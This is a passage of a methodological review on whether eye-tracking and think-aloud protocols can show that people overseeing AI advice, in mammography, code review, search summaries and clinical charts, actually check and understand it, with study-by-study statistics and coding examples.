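Across all seven models, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so gaze separated right decisions from wrong ones weakly at best. The support vector machine was as accurate as a rule that ignores gaze, but it separated right from wrong decisions no better than chance. Logistic regression was far less accurate but separated them better. Several models had their highest accuracy, 0.82 or 0.83, when the AI's advice was incorrect. Participants were right 82% of the time in that condition, so predicting that every decision was right would have been about as accurate.

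Judged by the area under the curve, all seven models using eye-tracking predicted people's confidence and mental effort slightly better than they predicted correct decisions, although Sun and colleagues say the opposite. The areas ranged from 0.59 to 0.67 for confidence and from 0.51 to 0.69 for effort. Models that used only a questionnaire, completed beforehand, about each person's background, knowledge of AI and trust in technology scored between 0.58 and 0.64 for correct decisions, at least as well as the eye-tracking models.

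Gaze may be more informative when researchers know where on the screen the errors are. In *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), Cho, Taylor and Unberath studied people checking a step in image-guided surgery in which software aligns a three-dimensional scan taken before the operation with an X-ray taken during it. The correct alignment is unknown during surgery, so a person must judge whether the two images match. Participants with some background in medical imaging estimated how far off the alignment was on 12 X-rays.

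Cho and colleagues divided each image into patches and gave each patch a weight according to how badly the two images matched there. They then calculated

weighted looking = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of patch i and dᵢ is the fixation time on it. People who looked more by this measure made smaller errors. Going from the least looking to the most went with a fall in error of about 22% of its range, and the number of fixations gave almost the same result. How widely people spread their gaze made no detectable difference.

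Both the sample and the measure have problems. Tracking failed for 12 of the 22 participants, leaving ten. The weighted total also rises when someone looks longer at every patch, even if they aim their gaze no better. Dividing it by total fixation time would have shown whether it helped to look in the right place or just to look longer. Larger studies of breast screening have since recorded both gaze and mistakes.

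### Radiologists reading with AI marks

AI tools for radiology usually mark suspicious areas on the image. The mark shows the radiologist where to look, and she may search the rest of the image less.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms had cancer. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds. With AI, the radiologists looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%. They also got better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without, and their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

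Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it was for this set of mammograms. But a narrower search is efficient only as long as the AI marks the right places, because if the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist's attention goes elsewhere.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the AI often failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

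Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. On the mammograms with false marks, the median proportion they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, while their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (The abstract links these shorter fixations to the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper, links them to the missed cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks, which supports the abstract.)

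Looking less was therefore associated with much worse decisions in one group of cases and better decisions in the other, where the AI's marks were false. The improvement is surprising because one might expect a mark to make readers more suspicious. The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers about spots that already worried them. In one case that AuntMinnie describes, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when reading without AI, but only two did when the AI had marked it with scores of 35 and 10.

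Gaze also changed far less than performance did. Fixations became about 6% less frequent while the detection rate nearly halved, so an employer watching a live gaze feed would have had little chance of spotting the problem. The absolute numbers are hard to compare with other studies, because people usually make two or three fixations a second and Taib and colleagues evidently counted only some of them.

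AI marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, the small experiment on chest radiographs, the marks drew radiologists to the lesion sooner, but their gaze then covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, and they took 4.9 seconds longer per case. All three radiologists read the images with marks first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have searched more with marks partly because the images were new to them.

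That gaze analysis covered only the cases in which the mark was right, but the cases with wrong marks matter too. On 12 normal radiographs with a false mark, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 58% without the mark to 17% with it, while the other two stayed above 80%. In the correctly marked cases, this radiologist was also the fastest of the three, with a median of 5.2 seconds, and looked at the smallest part of the lungs. With only three radiologists, this is anecdotal, but it fits a reader who accepts marks without much checking.

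How people turn the AI on can matter too. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues let dentists turn an AI on and off while looking for tooth decay in X-rays (*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, 2024). On average, the dentists first turned it on after 47 seconds, about 44% of the way through their time on the image, and had it on for 24% of that time. Their time looking at the panels around the image rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, but their time on the X-ray did not fall. They seem to have formed their own view before consulting the AI.

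In all these studies, the AI draws its findings on top of the X-ray, so a person fixating on a marked spot could be reading the mark or examining the tissue beneath it. Because the two overlap, researchers cannot calculate the explanation share, which compares time spent looking at the AI's explanation with time spent looking at the source data.

### Programmers reviewing code labelled as AI-generated

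Code reviewers might look harder at AI-generated code because it is worse, because it is unfamiliar or because they distrust AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code. They had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files, all written by people before AI coding tools became common. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated and shown with the instruction the AI had supposedly followed. Each passage had the label for some reviewers but not for others.

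Reviewers spent longer on the same code when it had the label. The difference was negligible for passages that took little time to review. They spent about 20 seconds instead of 15 on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. The extra time may not all come from distrust, because only labelled code came with the AI's supposed instruction. Fourteen reviewers said they used this instruction in their review, and some repeatedly looked back and forth between it and the code.

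Many reviewers said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues dispute this because the length of the jumps between fixations did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. But someone who reads a difficult passage twice makes jumps of the same length both times, and most people would call the second reading more thorough. The data show that reviewers did not read in smaller steps, which is a narrower claim than the "same scrutiny" in the paper's title.

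The more serious gap is that nobody knows whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code to make the task realistic but did not score whether reviewers found them. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults, but looking longer at labelled code would help in the same way only if that code contained the faults.

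Reviewers' accounts did not reliably match where they looked. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed how they reviewed, but even they tended to glance at the labelled passages or the instruction. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human-written code and reported paying little attention to AI-written code unless there was time to spare, but eye-tracking showed the manager spent more time looking at the labelled passages.

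Earlier studies summarised by Khojah and colleagues suggest that a label can also redirect attention. Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change. Tang and colleagues found that programmers switched more often between the code and its comments when they knew the code came from an AI. Looking at the tests may help, because a failing test can expose a fault that a reader would miss. Comments are less reliable because they describe what the code is supposed to do and may contain the same mistake as the code.

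### Summaries placed above their sources

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the list of links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the gaze of 36 people using simulated Google pages with these summaries for ten searches, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. People looked at the summary for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ten results for 14.8 seconds. If the results count as the source data, the explanation share was 27.3 / (27.3 + 14.8) = 0.65, more than twice the 0.29 for nurse schedulers who saw explanations.

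The results contained 2.8 times as many words as the summary, so length does not explain the difference. People spent 170 milliseconds per word on the summary and 34 on the results. Reading at 240 words a minute takes about 250 milliseconds per word, so people looked at the summary long enough to read roughly two thirds of it and at the results long enough to read about a seventh.

Position explains at least part of this. The summary was always at the top, and on average only 44% of the page was visible without scrolling. People have long looked most at the top left of search pages, whatever appears there. Allawati and colleagues did not swap the summary and the results, so they cannot separate the effect of the AI's text from that of its position.

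The page also gave people little help with checking the summary. Allawati and colleagues removed the links that normally connect a summary to its sources, because the links did not work with the eye-tracking equipment. Anyone who wanted to verify a sentence had to guess which result it came from. Of the 33 people who answered questions about trust, 15 said they trusted the ordinary results more and 12 said they trusted the summary more. Eight of the 33 mentioned the need to check AI summaries.

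The participants were searching for information rather than approving the summary, and Allawati and colleagues did not score whether they found correct answers. The snippets under the links are also only a guide to the sources, since people could open the full web pages. The 0.65 is best taken as describing what people do when nobody has asked them to check.

### Noticing a problem and settling it

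Only three of these experiments compared gaze across known kinds of AI mistake, or compared mistaken advice with sound advice:

| Mistake | Looking at the AI's output | Looking at the source data | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose (Festor and colleagues) | 37% more fixations than for safe advice | No clear change | Doctors would have stopped 83% |
| Wrong verdict on a claim (Sun and colleagues) | More eye movements than for correct advice | More fixations than with correct advice | 82% right, against 77% with correct advice |
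| Missed cancer (Taib and colleagues) | No mark on the cancer to look at | 6% fewer fixations per second than without AI | 39% detected, against 71% without AI |
| False mark on a mammogram (Taib and colleagues) | Fixations 4% shorter than without AI | Not separable from the mark | 39% cleared, against 21% without AI |

People looked more when wrong advice visibly conflicted with something they already knew or could see. The doctors had chosen a dose themselves before seeing an unsafe one, and the fact-checkers had the contradicting evidence in front of them. When an AI misses a cancer, the radiologist sees no such conflict unless they have already found the cancer. This matches response-time findings that people slow down when they disagree with an AI, but not when both have made the same mistake. Overseers who examine a case before seeing the AI's output, as the doctors had to and the dentists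 chose to, at least have their own view to compare with it.

People who notice a problem do not reliably look next at the information that would resolve it. The fact-checkers looked at the evidence, while the doctors concentrated on the AI screen. The doctors may have remembered all they needed, which a fixation count cannot rule out. People can also look away from the source data when there is no mistake, as the nurse schedulers gave less of their attention to the shift plan when they saw explanations of ordinary suggestions.

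In their spacecraft simulation, Bahner and colleagues listed the facts needed to settle each case and recorded whether people looked at them. None of these gaze studies did the same, though Cho and colleagues came closest by weighting the mismatched parts of the X-ray. Applying Bahner's approach to breast screening would mean checking whether a reader ever looked at the cancer that the AI had missed. A reader who never looked there needs to search more widely, whereas one who looked at the cancer and dismissed it needs help interpreting what she sees.

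## Why looking at the source data does not show that it was understood

If a breast-screening reader looks at a cancer and still clears the mammogram, her gaze record can't show whether she noticed the cancer and misjudged it or never noticed it. Most gaze researchers avoid this difficulty by assuming that people think about whatever they look at.

The best-known form of this assumption comes from Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's 1980 theory of reading. They proposed that readers process only the word they are looking at (the eye-mind assumption) and process it as fully as they can before moving on (the immediacy assumption). If both are true, the time a reader spends on a word measures the time needed to process it. This works fairly well on average, since people look longer at long words and rare ones. But a reader can process a word without understanding what it implies. Even if the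 assumption always held, a doctor's gaze on a test result would show only that she had read it, not that she had realised it contradicted the AI's summary.

### Looking without seeing

Even experts doing familiar work can look straight at something without noticing it. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this kind of failure inattentional blindness.

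The gorilla is a poor model of an AI's mistake, because nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, and ignoring irrelevant things is part of searching well. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five such studies in radiology. Some used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, but the radiologists were not searching for the mass either. An overseer is supposed to be looking for evidence that the AI is wrong, so one might hope that she would notice it when she looked at it.

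### Following a wrong diagnosis after checking it

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested people in that position. It used the same kind of spacecraft simulation as Bahner and colleagues, in which people click to open the readings needed to verify an automated diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on them. The next day, 42 of them worked with an aid and 14 without one. Manzey and colleagues told the students with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one incorrectly.

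Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The difficulty of the data is unlikely to explain this, because 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Unlike in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had not opened a significantly higher proportion of the necessary readings than those who missed it. But they spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while the students who missed it kept to their usual pace. I suspect they slowed down mostly because they had already noticed that something was wrong.

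In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested what people had taken in. They had 88 students work with the most automated version of the aid, which also carried out the repair once the student approved it. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as the student had responded, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what the critical relations between them were.

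Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis this time, and five of them had opened all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

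Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can keep checking from habit after they have stopped paying attention to what the checks reveal. I find this plausible, but the evidence has two gaps. The simulation recorded clicks, not gaze, so a student may have opened a reading without looking at it. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may have seen the true figure, then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. In either case, a log would record a full check.

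The difference between looking at evidence and understanding it matters for how we assign blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of wrongly following a system. In weak automation bias, people don't consult accessible evidence that contradicts the system, which the paper associates with negligence. In strong automation bias, people are aware of such evidence but follow the system anyway. A student who opened every reading and took none of it in fits neither description. Someone with only a gaze log might mistake that student for a diligent checker or for a person who knowingly ignored the evidence.

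### Reading with the mind elsewhere

Much oversight consists of reading, and most people have reached the bottom of a page and realised they remember none of it. In one experiment on this "mindless reading", four undergraduates each read the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in front of an eye tracker, over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. They pressed a key whenever they noticed they had zoned out. A prompt also appeared every two to four minutes, and about 9% of the time they were zoning out when it appeared and had not noticed.

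When the four readers' attention lapsed, their eyes kept moving through the text, but they tended to look at individual words for longer than in normal reading. How long they looked at a word also depended less on its length and how common it was. Four readers is a very small sample, although each contributed many hours of data. If the pattern holds for people overseeing AI, they would spend longer looking at the source data when their attention lapsed, and a reviewer who had stopped following a contract would appear to be studying it closely.

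### Predicting comprehension from eye movements

Total looking time is a crude measure, so a statistical model that uses every fixation might predict understanding better. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, using eye-movement recordings of 360 native English speakers reading *Guardian* articles. After each paragraph, which averaged 109 words, the reader answered one multiple-choice question without being able to look back. Half of the readers saw the question before the paragraph, as an overseer checking a particular claim would. The task for the models was to predict whether each answer was right.

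Shubi and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of right answers and the proportion of wrong answers that a model labels correctly. Labelling every answer "right" therefore scores only 50%. They also trained a model that was given the paragraph and the question but no eye movements. This baseline matters because a model can learn which questions are harder from the text and from how other people answered.

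| New to the model | Ordinary reading: text only | Ordinary reading: best model with gaze | Question seen first: text only | Question seen first: best model with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.8% | 55.5% | 51.8% | 53.8% |
| Reader | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Both | 55.2% | 57.1% | 50.5% | 55.1% |

Adding eye-movement data raised the best score in every row, but mostly by a point or two. Only two of the six gains were statistically significant: the one for new readers in ordinary reading and the one for new texts when people had seen the question. The largest gain, 4.6 points, comes from the smallest set of test data. The figures also overstate the benefit of eye-movement data, because the best model varied between comparisons and nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

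In ordinary reading, people answered about 812 of every 1,000 questions correctly and 188 incorrectly. If each model does equally well on right and wrong answers, the text-only model would flag about 119 of the 188 mistakes when applied to new readers, along with 300 correct answers. Adding gaze data would catch roughly two more mistakes and avoid eight false alarms. A manager who knew which documents people generally misread would therefore spot mistakes almost as well as one who used eye trackers.

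Later work has not changed this result much. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for models that interpret eye movements during reading. It reports the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. On the *Guardian* recordings, the best model with gaze scored 0.629, compared with 0.611 for text alone. On two other sets of comprehension data, the gains were 0.015 and 0.027. Reading speed alone scored between 0.496 and 0.519 on the three sets, so how fast people read barely predicts whether they will answer correctly.

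*LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a personal device, which uses eye movements and the length and frequency of each word. On the same recordings, it scored 0.529 for new texts, 0.554 for new readers and 0.520 when both were new. It beat an earlier model that used only gaze, but its pooled score of 0.542 is well below the 0.611 that EyeBench reports for a model that used no eye-movement data.

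Weak results could mean that eye movements contain little information about comprehension or that the models extract it badly, and Shubi and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Eye movements do contain information about readers, since the best gaze model in EyeBench scores 83 at detecting dyslexia, while text alone does no better than the chance score of 50. The comprehension test may be part of the problem. A single multiple-choice question is a noisy measure because a reader can guess correctly, or understand the paragraph but forget the detail being tested. Longer tests might reveal a stronger link, but cheaper equipment in an office is unlikely to do better than the laboratory tracker used for these recordings, which took 1,000 samples a second.

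### Gaze and knowing when you are wrong

Gaze might show how well people monitor themselves even if it shows little about what they understand. Dhengre, Ackerman and Rothrock (2025) examined this in *Eye-tracking as a lens into meta-reasoning*. They repeated one of Ackerman's experiments on geometric problems with 54 university students, who wore eye-tracking glasses while they worked.

Two eye-tracking measures helped to predict both success and confidence: average pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and the number of times the student looked at parts of the problem. The best model of confidence included eye-tracking measures. Dhengre and colleagues suggest that eye-tracking could be useful where asking people to rate their confidence is impractical.

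In comparisons between students, gaze measures identified those who solved more problems. They did not reliably identify those who were more confident or had better resolution, meaning their confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

The result on resolution matters most for judging how well overseers monitor their own understanding. Two reviewers who are right equally often can differ greatly in how well they sense their own mistakes, but a measure that tracks success would rate them the same. An employer could use gaze to identify the more accurate reviewers without learning which of them know when to ask for help.

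A sample of 54 can miss a real link, though. A correlation between a gaze measure and resolution would have to exceed about 0.27 to be statistically significant, and a resolution score based on a limited number of problems is imprecise. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest relationship, but it does mean that nobody should use these measures to certify that someone monitors their own understanding well.

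### When a failure to look is informative

Gaze data is much more useful for showing that someone did not check than for showing that they understood what they saw. A planner who never looks at the cells that would reveal a staffing gap can't have used them to verify the AI's suggestion, unless she got the information some other way. In another experiment with the spacecraft simulation, all nine people who caught a wrong diagnosis during a daytime session had opened every necessary reading. The seven who followed it had opened an average of 61.5% of them.

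Bayes' rule gives the strength of each kind of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if she took in the data / chance of the observation if she did not)

Suppose an AI's summary says a patient's kidneys are working normally, but a blood test on page four of the chart shows they are not. Based on similar cases, 60 of every 100 doctors reviewing such a summary take in the test result. Of those 60, 57 look at it during the review and the other 3 already know it.

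We also need to know how often doctors look at the result without taking it in. As a rough stand-in, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' two experiments had opened all the necessary readings, or 55%. Applying that to the other 40 doctors gives:

| | Took in the result | Did not take it in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at it | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Never looked at it | 3 | 18 | 21 |

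The chance that a doctor took in the result rises from 60% to 57/79, or 72%, if she looked at it, and falls to 3/21, or 14%, if she never did. In the formula, looking multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, while not looking divides them by 9. The figures depend on the assumptions, but not looking remains stronger evidence than looking as long as people who take in the data have nearly always looked at it and people who don't take it in have often looked too.

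The rule, then, is to treat a failure to look at decisive data as strong evidence that the person did not check it, and a look as only weak evidence that they understood it. Before applying the first half, one has to rule out the other ways in which they could have got the information:

- Memory or prior knowledge. Suppose the doctors had seen the blood test that morning, and half of those who knew the result did not look again. Thirty of the 60 would then never look, and the chance that a doctor who didn't look knew the result would be 30/48, or about 63%. Not looking would be almost uninformative. The intensive-care doctors who did not return to the chart after seeing an unsafe dose were in much this position.
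- Peripheral vision. People can notice a large shadow on an X-ray from the corner of their eye, but they can't read a small number that way.
- A faulty recording. If the tracker lost the gaze for several seconds or was off by a centimetre, the doctor may have looked at the result without the software registering it.

Before they see the recordings, researchers should also decide which data are decisive. Otherwise they can always find something that a reviewer who made a mistake didn't look at. Moray and Inagaki's argument about complacency also implies that a failure to look doesn't prove carelessness.

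More detailed gaze data on the 79 doctors who looked would probably not separate the 57 from the 22 with much confidence. A more direct test would be to ask each doctor what the blood test showed, as Manzey and colleagues asked their students about the readings.

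## Thinking aloud while checking an AI's work

In concurrent think-aloud, people voice their thoughts as they work, and researchers record and transcribe what they say. A remark such as "that's not normal" can show that a doctor took in an abnormal blood test, which a gaze record usually can't. A reviewer may even say that she is lost, which is about as close as anyone can get to observing her monitoring her own understanding. But the recording is useful only if talking doesn't much change how she reviews and she voices enough of what she is thinking.

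### Saying thoughts and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report whatever they are attending to at that moment. The risk of disturbing their thinking depends on what they have to do to a thought before they can say it:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words, and the person simply says it.
- At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. A radiologist does this when she says "bright patch, left side".
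- At Level 3, the person has to do something more with the thought, such as working out a reason for it or deciding whether it is of the kind the researcher wants. Drivers in some experiments had to report every traffic hazard they noticed, so they had to keep checking whether each thing they saw counted.

Ericsson and Simon predict that talking changes people's thinking only if the instructions call for information they would not otherwise have attended to. Levels 1 and 2 should therefore not change the course of thought, but Level 3 may. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes how explaining oneself to a listener alters thinking by leading people to unpack their thoughts, check that they are making sense and lean towards orderly methods that are easy to describe. A reviewer who normally skims for odd numbers might instead go through a summary line by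 line because that is easier to explain.

A researcher could correctly instruct a doctor checking an AI's summary of a patient's chart, "Check this as you normally would, and say whatever goes through your mind. Don't explain anything to me." It would be a mistake to ask her to say why she accepts or rejects each statement and whether she understands it. Asking about her understanding makes her consider a question she might never have asked herself, so researchers have to wait for her to comment on it unprompted.

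Most people are used to explaining themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend practice on simple tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone doing this properly produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four" instead of an account of the method. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, had oncologists practise by talking through their choice of shoes that morning. They accepted the thought that white shoes were a bad idea in the rain, and corrected people who explained afterwards why they had picked brown ones. (The exercise was an odd choice, because the oncologists had to remember a decision they had already made.)

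Thinking aloud is impractical in many real settings. As Ericsson and Simon point out, a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. Researchers therefore recreate the task elsewhere, which is easier to do for on-screen document review than for bedside work.

### Tests of whether talking changes the task

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, by Fox, Ericsson and Best, is the broadest test of the theory. It combines 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no relation to performance (r = −0.03, or less than 0.1% of the variation). Describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions did change performance, mostly for the better. Ericsson's theory predicted this difference, though he was also one of the people testing it.

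Every kind of verbal reporting tended to slow people down, so response times from think-aloud sessions are a poor guide to how long the same people would take in silence. The nurse schedulers in Rollwagen and colleagues' study thought aloud both with and without explanations, so the two versions can still be compared, but the schedulers would probably have worked faster without talking.

Although the average effect of thinking aloud is near zero, some experiments have found that talking hinders people when they recognise faces or solve puzzles that require a sudden insight. Reading a scan may be more like recognising a face than doing mental arithmetic, so the average is less reassuring for radiologists than for people who check text.

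Two recent studies tested the effect of thinking aloud while also tracking people's eyes. In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 41 people work out how electronic circuits functioned to set their switches correctly. Twenty thought aloud and 21 worked in silence. The groups did not differ significantly in time, number of attempts or unnecessary clicks. Fixations averaged 274 milliseconds in the talking group and 267 in the silent one. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated 66,806 fixations as independent although they came from only 41 people, which makes chance differences look meaningful. Walendy and colleagues advise caution and consider the difference too small to matter.

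Benz, Taha and Vorholzer (2026), in *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets*, studied a task closer to checking evidence. Twenty physics students looked at two diagrams of measurements, one with few data points and one with many, and decided whether an object had been sliding, sticking or both. Each student thought aloud for one diagram and worked silently on the other. They found no significant difference between thinking aloud and working silently in the students' written justifications (p = 0.805) or their fixations (p = 0.713).

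The p-value of about 0.80 for the justifications means that if talking made no difference at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 80% of the time. It does not mean there is an 80% chance that talking makes no difference. Benz and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that finding no difference does not establish that the conditions were equivalent. At one point they also describe comparing the think-aloud data with the whole sample, which included those same data. If they ran the comparison that way, a real difference would have been even harder to find.

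A small study can rule out very little. In an invented example, 20 reviewers think aloud and 20 work silently, and each checks one faulty summary. Fifteen of those who think aloud find the fault, compared with 12 of the silent reviewers. The difference of 15 percentage points is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 points, so thinking aloud could have made the reviews somewhat worse or much better.

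Researchers who want to show that thinking aloud makes no important difference have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate, then show that the plausible range for the actual difference lies within that limit. If the limit were 5 points and each person checked one summary, they would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. They would need fewer if each person checked several summaries. A study with groups the size of Walendy and colleagues' would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

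### Coding a transcript for monitoring

Once researchers have a transcript, they divide it into statements and sort these into categories. For monitoring, the most useful division is between statements about the case, statements about the AI and statements about the reviewer's own understanding. Take again the AI summary that wrongly describes a patient's kidneys as normal. The blood test in the chart shows a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are failing. A doctor checking the summary says:

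| | Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Seventy-one, came in with pneumonia." | The case |
| 2 | "Kidneys normal. Okay." | The case |
| 3 | "It always leaves the kidneys till last." | The AI |
| 4 | "Creatinine one-ninety. That's not normal." | The case |
| 5 | "So where did it get 'normal' from?" | The AI |
| 6 | "Was this before or after the fluids?" | The case |
| 7 | "Hang on, I've lost track of the dates." | Her own understanding |
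| 8 | "Page two says Tuesday." | The case |
| 9 | "No, I'm not sure I follow this." | Her own understanding |
| 10 | "I'll ring the ward." | What she will do next |

Only statements 7 and 9 are explicit monitoring. Statement 10 is control, because she acts on her doubt instead of approving the summary. Statement 4 is the best evidence of comprehension in the transcript, even though she doesn't mention understanding, because she could hardly have made the remark without taking in the test result.

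Other statements are harder to classify. The "okay" in statement 2 could mean that she agrees or only that she has read the line. Statement 6 is a question about the patient, but it also shows something she doesn't know. A codebook might count a statement as about her understanding only if she mentions knowing, following or being lost. Coders could apply that rule consistently, but they would miss statement 6. A looser rule would include it but leave coders more room to disagree.

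The categories also have to suit the work. A data analyst checking an AI's analysis might read through the steps of the calculation or inspect the data directly. A codebook for analysts' remarks should separate those about the procedure from those about the data, so that researchers can see which kind of check exposed a fault.

Coders should not know whether the reviewer's verdict was right, because a coder who knows the reviewer missed an error may interpret every "okay" as complacency. Researchers can then compare the codes with whether each verdict was right. If a reviewer voices doubt on 6 of the 10 summaries she gets wrong and 8 of the 40 she gets right, the area under the curve is 0.7. Her spoken doubts would then distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones somewhat better than participants' confidence ratings did in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, where the area was 0.62.

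### What people say when they read an AI's output

Anjara and colleagues applied the method to ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid. An AI had scored the risk that a patient's lung cancer would return. The oncologists said what they thought of the score alone, and then of the score with an explanation, which consisted of a few similar patients from the hospital's records. Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood how it was supposed to work.

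The transcripts are more informative than that count, which seems to come partly from yes-or-no questions asked at the end. Some oncologists thought the AI had calculated the risk by comparing the patient with the two or three others on the screen, when it had learned from more than a thousand. One asked which of these explanations was true, and so had noticed a gap in their own understanding. A colleague who assumed that the AI used only a few patients would have made no monitoring statement, because they would have believed they understood it.

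The oncologists had nothing to approve or reject, so the study can't show whether confusion led to worse decisions. Most of them also thought aloud in English, although their working language was Spanish. Anjara and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited what the oncologists expressed.

Jacobs, Haas and Kiesler (2025), in *Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback*, linked what people said to what they did next. Twenty students in an introductory programming course thought aloud as they read an AI's comments on their code. The students were learners, not overseers, but they had to decide whether to act on what an AI had told them. Jacobs and colleagues recorded whether the code then got better, got worse, changed in both ways or stayed the same. Their counts work out as follows:

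| What students said about the AI's comment | Statements | Code improved | Code got worse, or both | No related change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecific agreement, such as "ah, okay" | 89 | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| A thought that showed understanding, such as naming the change needed | 79 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| A need for more information | 88 | 28% | 11% | 60% |
| Disagreement, or a complaint that the comment was irrelevant or already known | 76 | 11% | 9% | 80% |

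Jacobs and colleagues report that expressions of understanding made up 43.6% of the statements preceding setbacks and mixed results, more than any other type. They also made up 45.5% of all statements, so their frequency before setbacks is not evidence of misplaced confidence.

The difference between the first two rows is more revealing. Students who said something that demonstrated understanding made their code worse, at least in part, much less often than students who only said "okay". For overseers, this suggests that a specific remark about what an output implies is a better sign of understanding than general agreement. The gap is probably inflated, though, because naming a change and then making it are almost the same act, and the researchers who judged the remarks could watch the change on video.

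Doubts in a think-aloud transcript are not evidence of a cautious verdict, because doubt doesn't always make people careful. In Benz and colleagues' study, students who looked at the smaller dataset often said that they needed more data, yet they tended to read too much into single data points. In 75% of cases they chose a conclusion that the small dataset did not support. Half of the students had already seen the larger dataset, which did support that conclusion, so some may have carried it over.

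Interviews can resemble think-aloud studies but collect a different kind of speech. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They saw two correct AI warnings that a patient would get worse, along with explanations from two methods that disagreed about the reasons. The disagreement did not trouble them much as long as the warning was accurate. Twelve linked their trust to whether the AI agreed with their own way of thinking.

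These are considered opinions given in reply to questions, so they are Level 3 reports in Ericsson and Simon's terms. They help designers learn what clinicians want from an explanation, but they can't show whether a clinician who reads one during a shift notices that she hasn't understood it. Both warnings were also correct, so the interviews don't show how the clinicians would react to a plausible explanation of a false alarm.

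### Disagreement between coders

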